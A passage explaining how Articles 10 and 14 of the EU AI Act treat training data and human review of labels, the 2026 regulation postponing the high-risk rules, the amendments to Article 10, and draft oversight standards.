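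The European Commission's *Article 10* covers the data used to train, validate and test a system. It requires the data to suit the system's purpose, adequately represent the people it will be used on, and be as complete and accurate as possible. Providers need suitable practices for labelling and cleaning the data, and must look for harmful biases, especially where a system's outputs influence its future inputs. That would include a model that learns from labels suggested by its predecessor.

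Neither Article 10 nor Article 14 specifically requires a person to review training labels, or a provider to measure how many errors reviewers catch. A nurse who approves labels before training is not overseeing a system in use, so Article 14 does not clearly protect her from automation bias. The European Union paper does not fill this gap, because it focuses on systems in operation and offers practical advice rather than legal interpretation. A provider could still use planted errors or blind audits as evidence that it meets Article 10.

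Neither article applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted in July, postponed the rules for high-risk systems, partly because technical standards were late. The rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to the sensitive uses listed in Annex III of the Act, and from 2 August 2028 to systems covered by the product safety laws in Annex I. Systems already on the market before the relevant date generally fall under the rules only if their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

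The amendments left Article 14 unchanged. They revised two paragraphs of Article 10 and deleted another, which had allowed providers to process sensitive personal data to detect and correct bias. That permission is now in a new Article 4a and covers more organisations. The requirements for labelling and accuracy remain.

Technical standards may eventually give more detail on how to meet these duties. *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) includes a draft European standard on human oversight, which DIN, the German standards body, published in August. Laux and Ruschemeier want such standards to refer to current research on automation bias, so that providers have to consider both whether users have been warned and whether their safeguards work.
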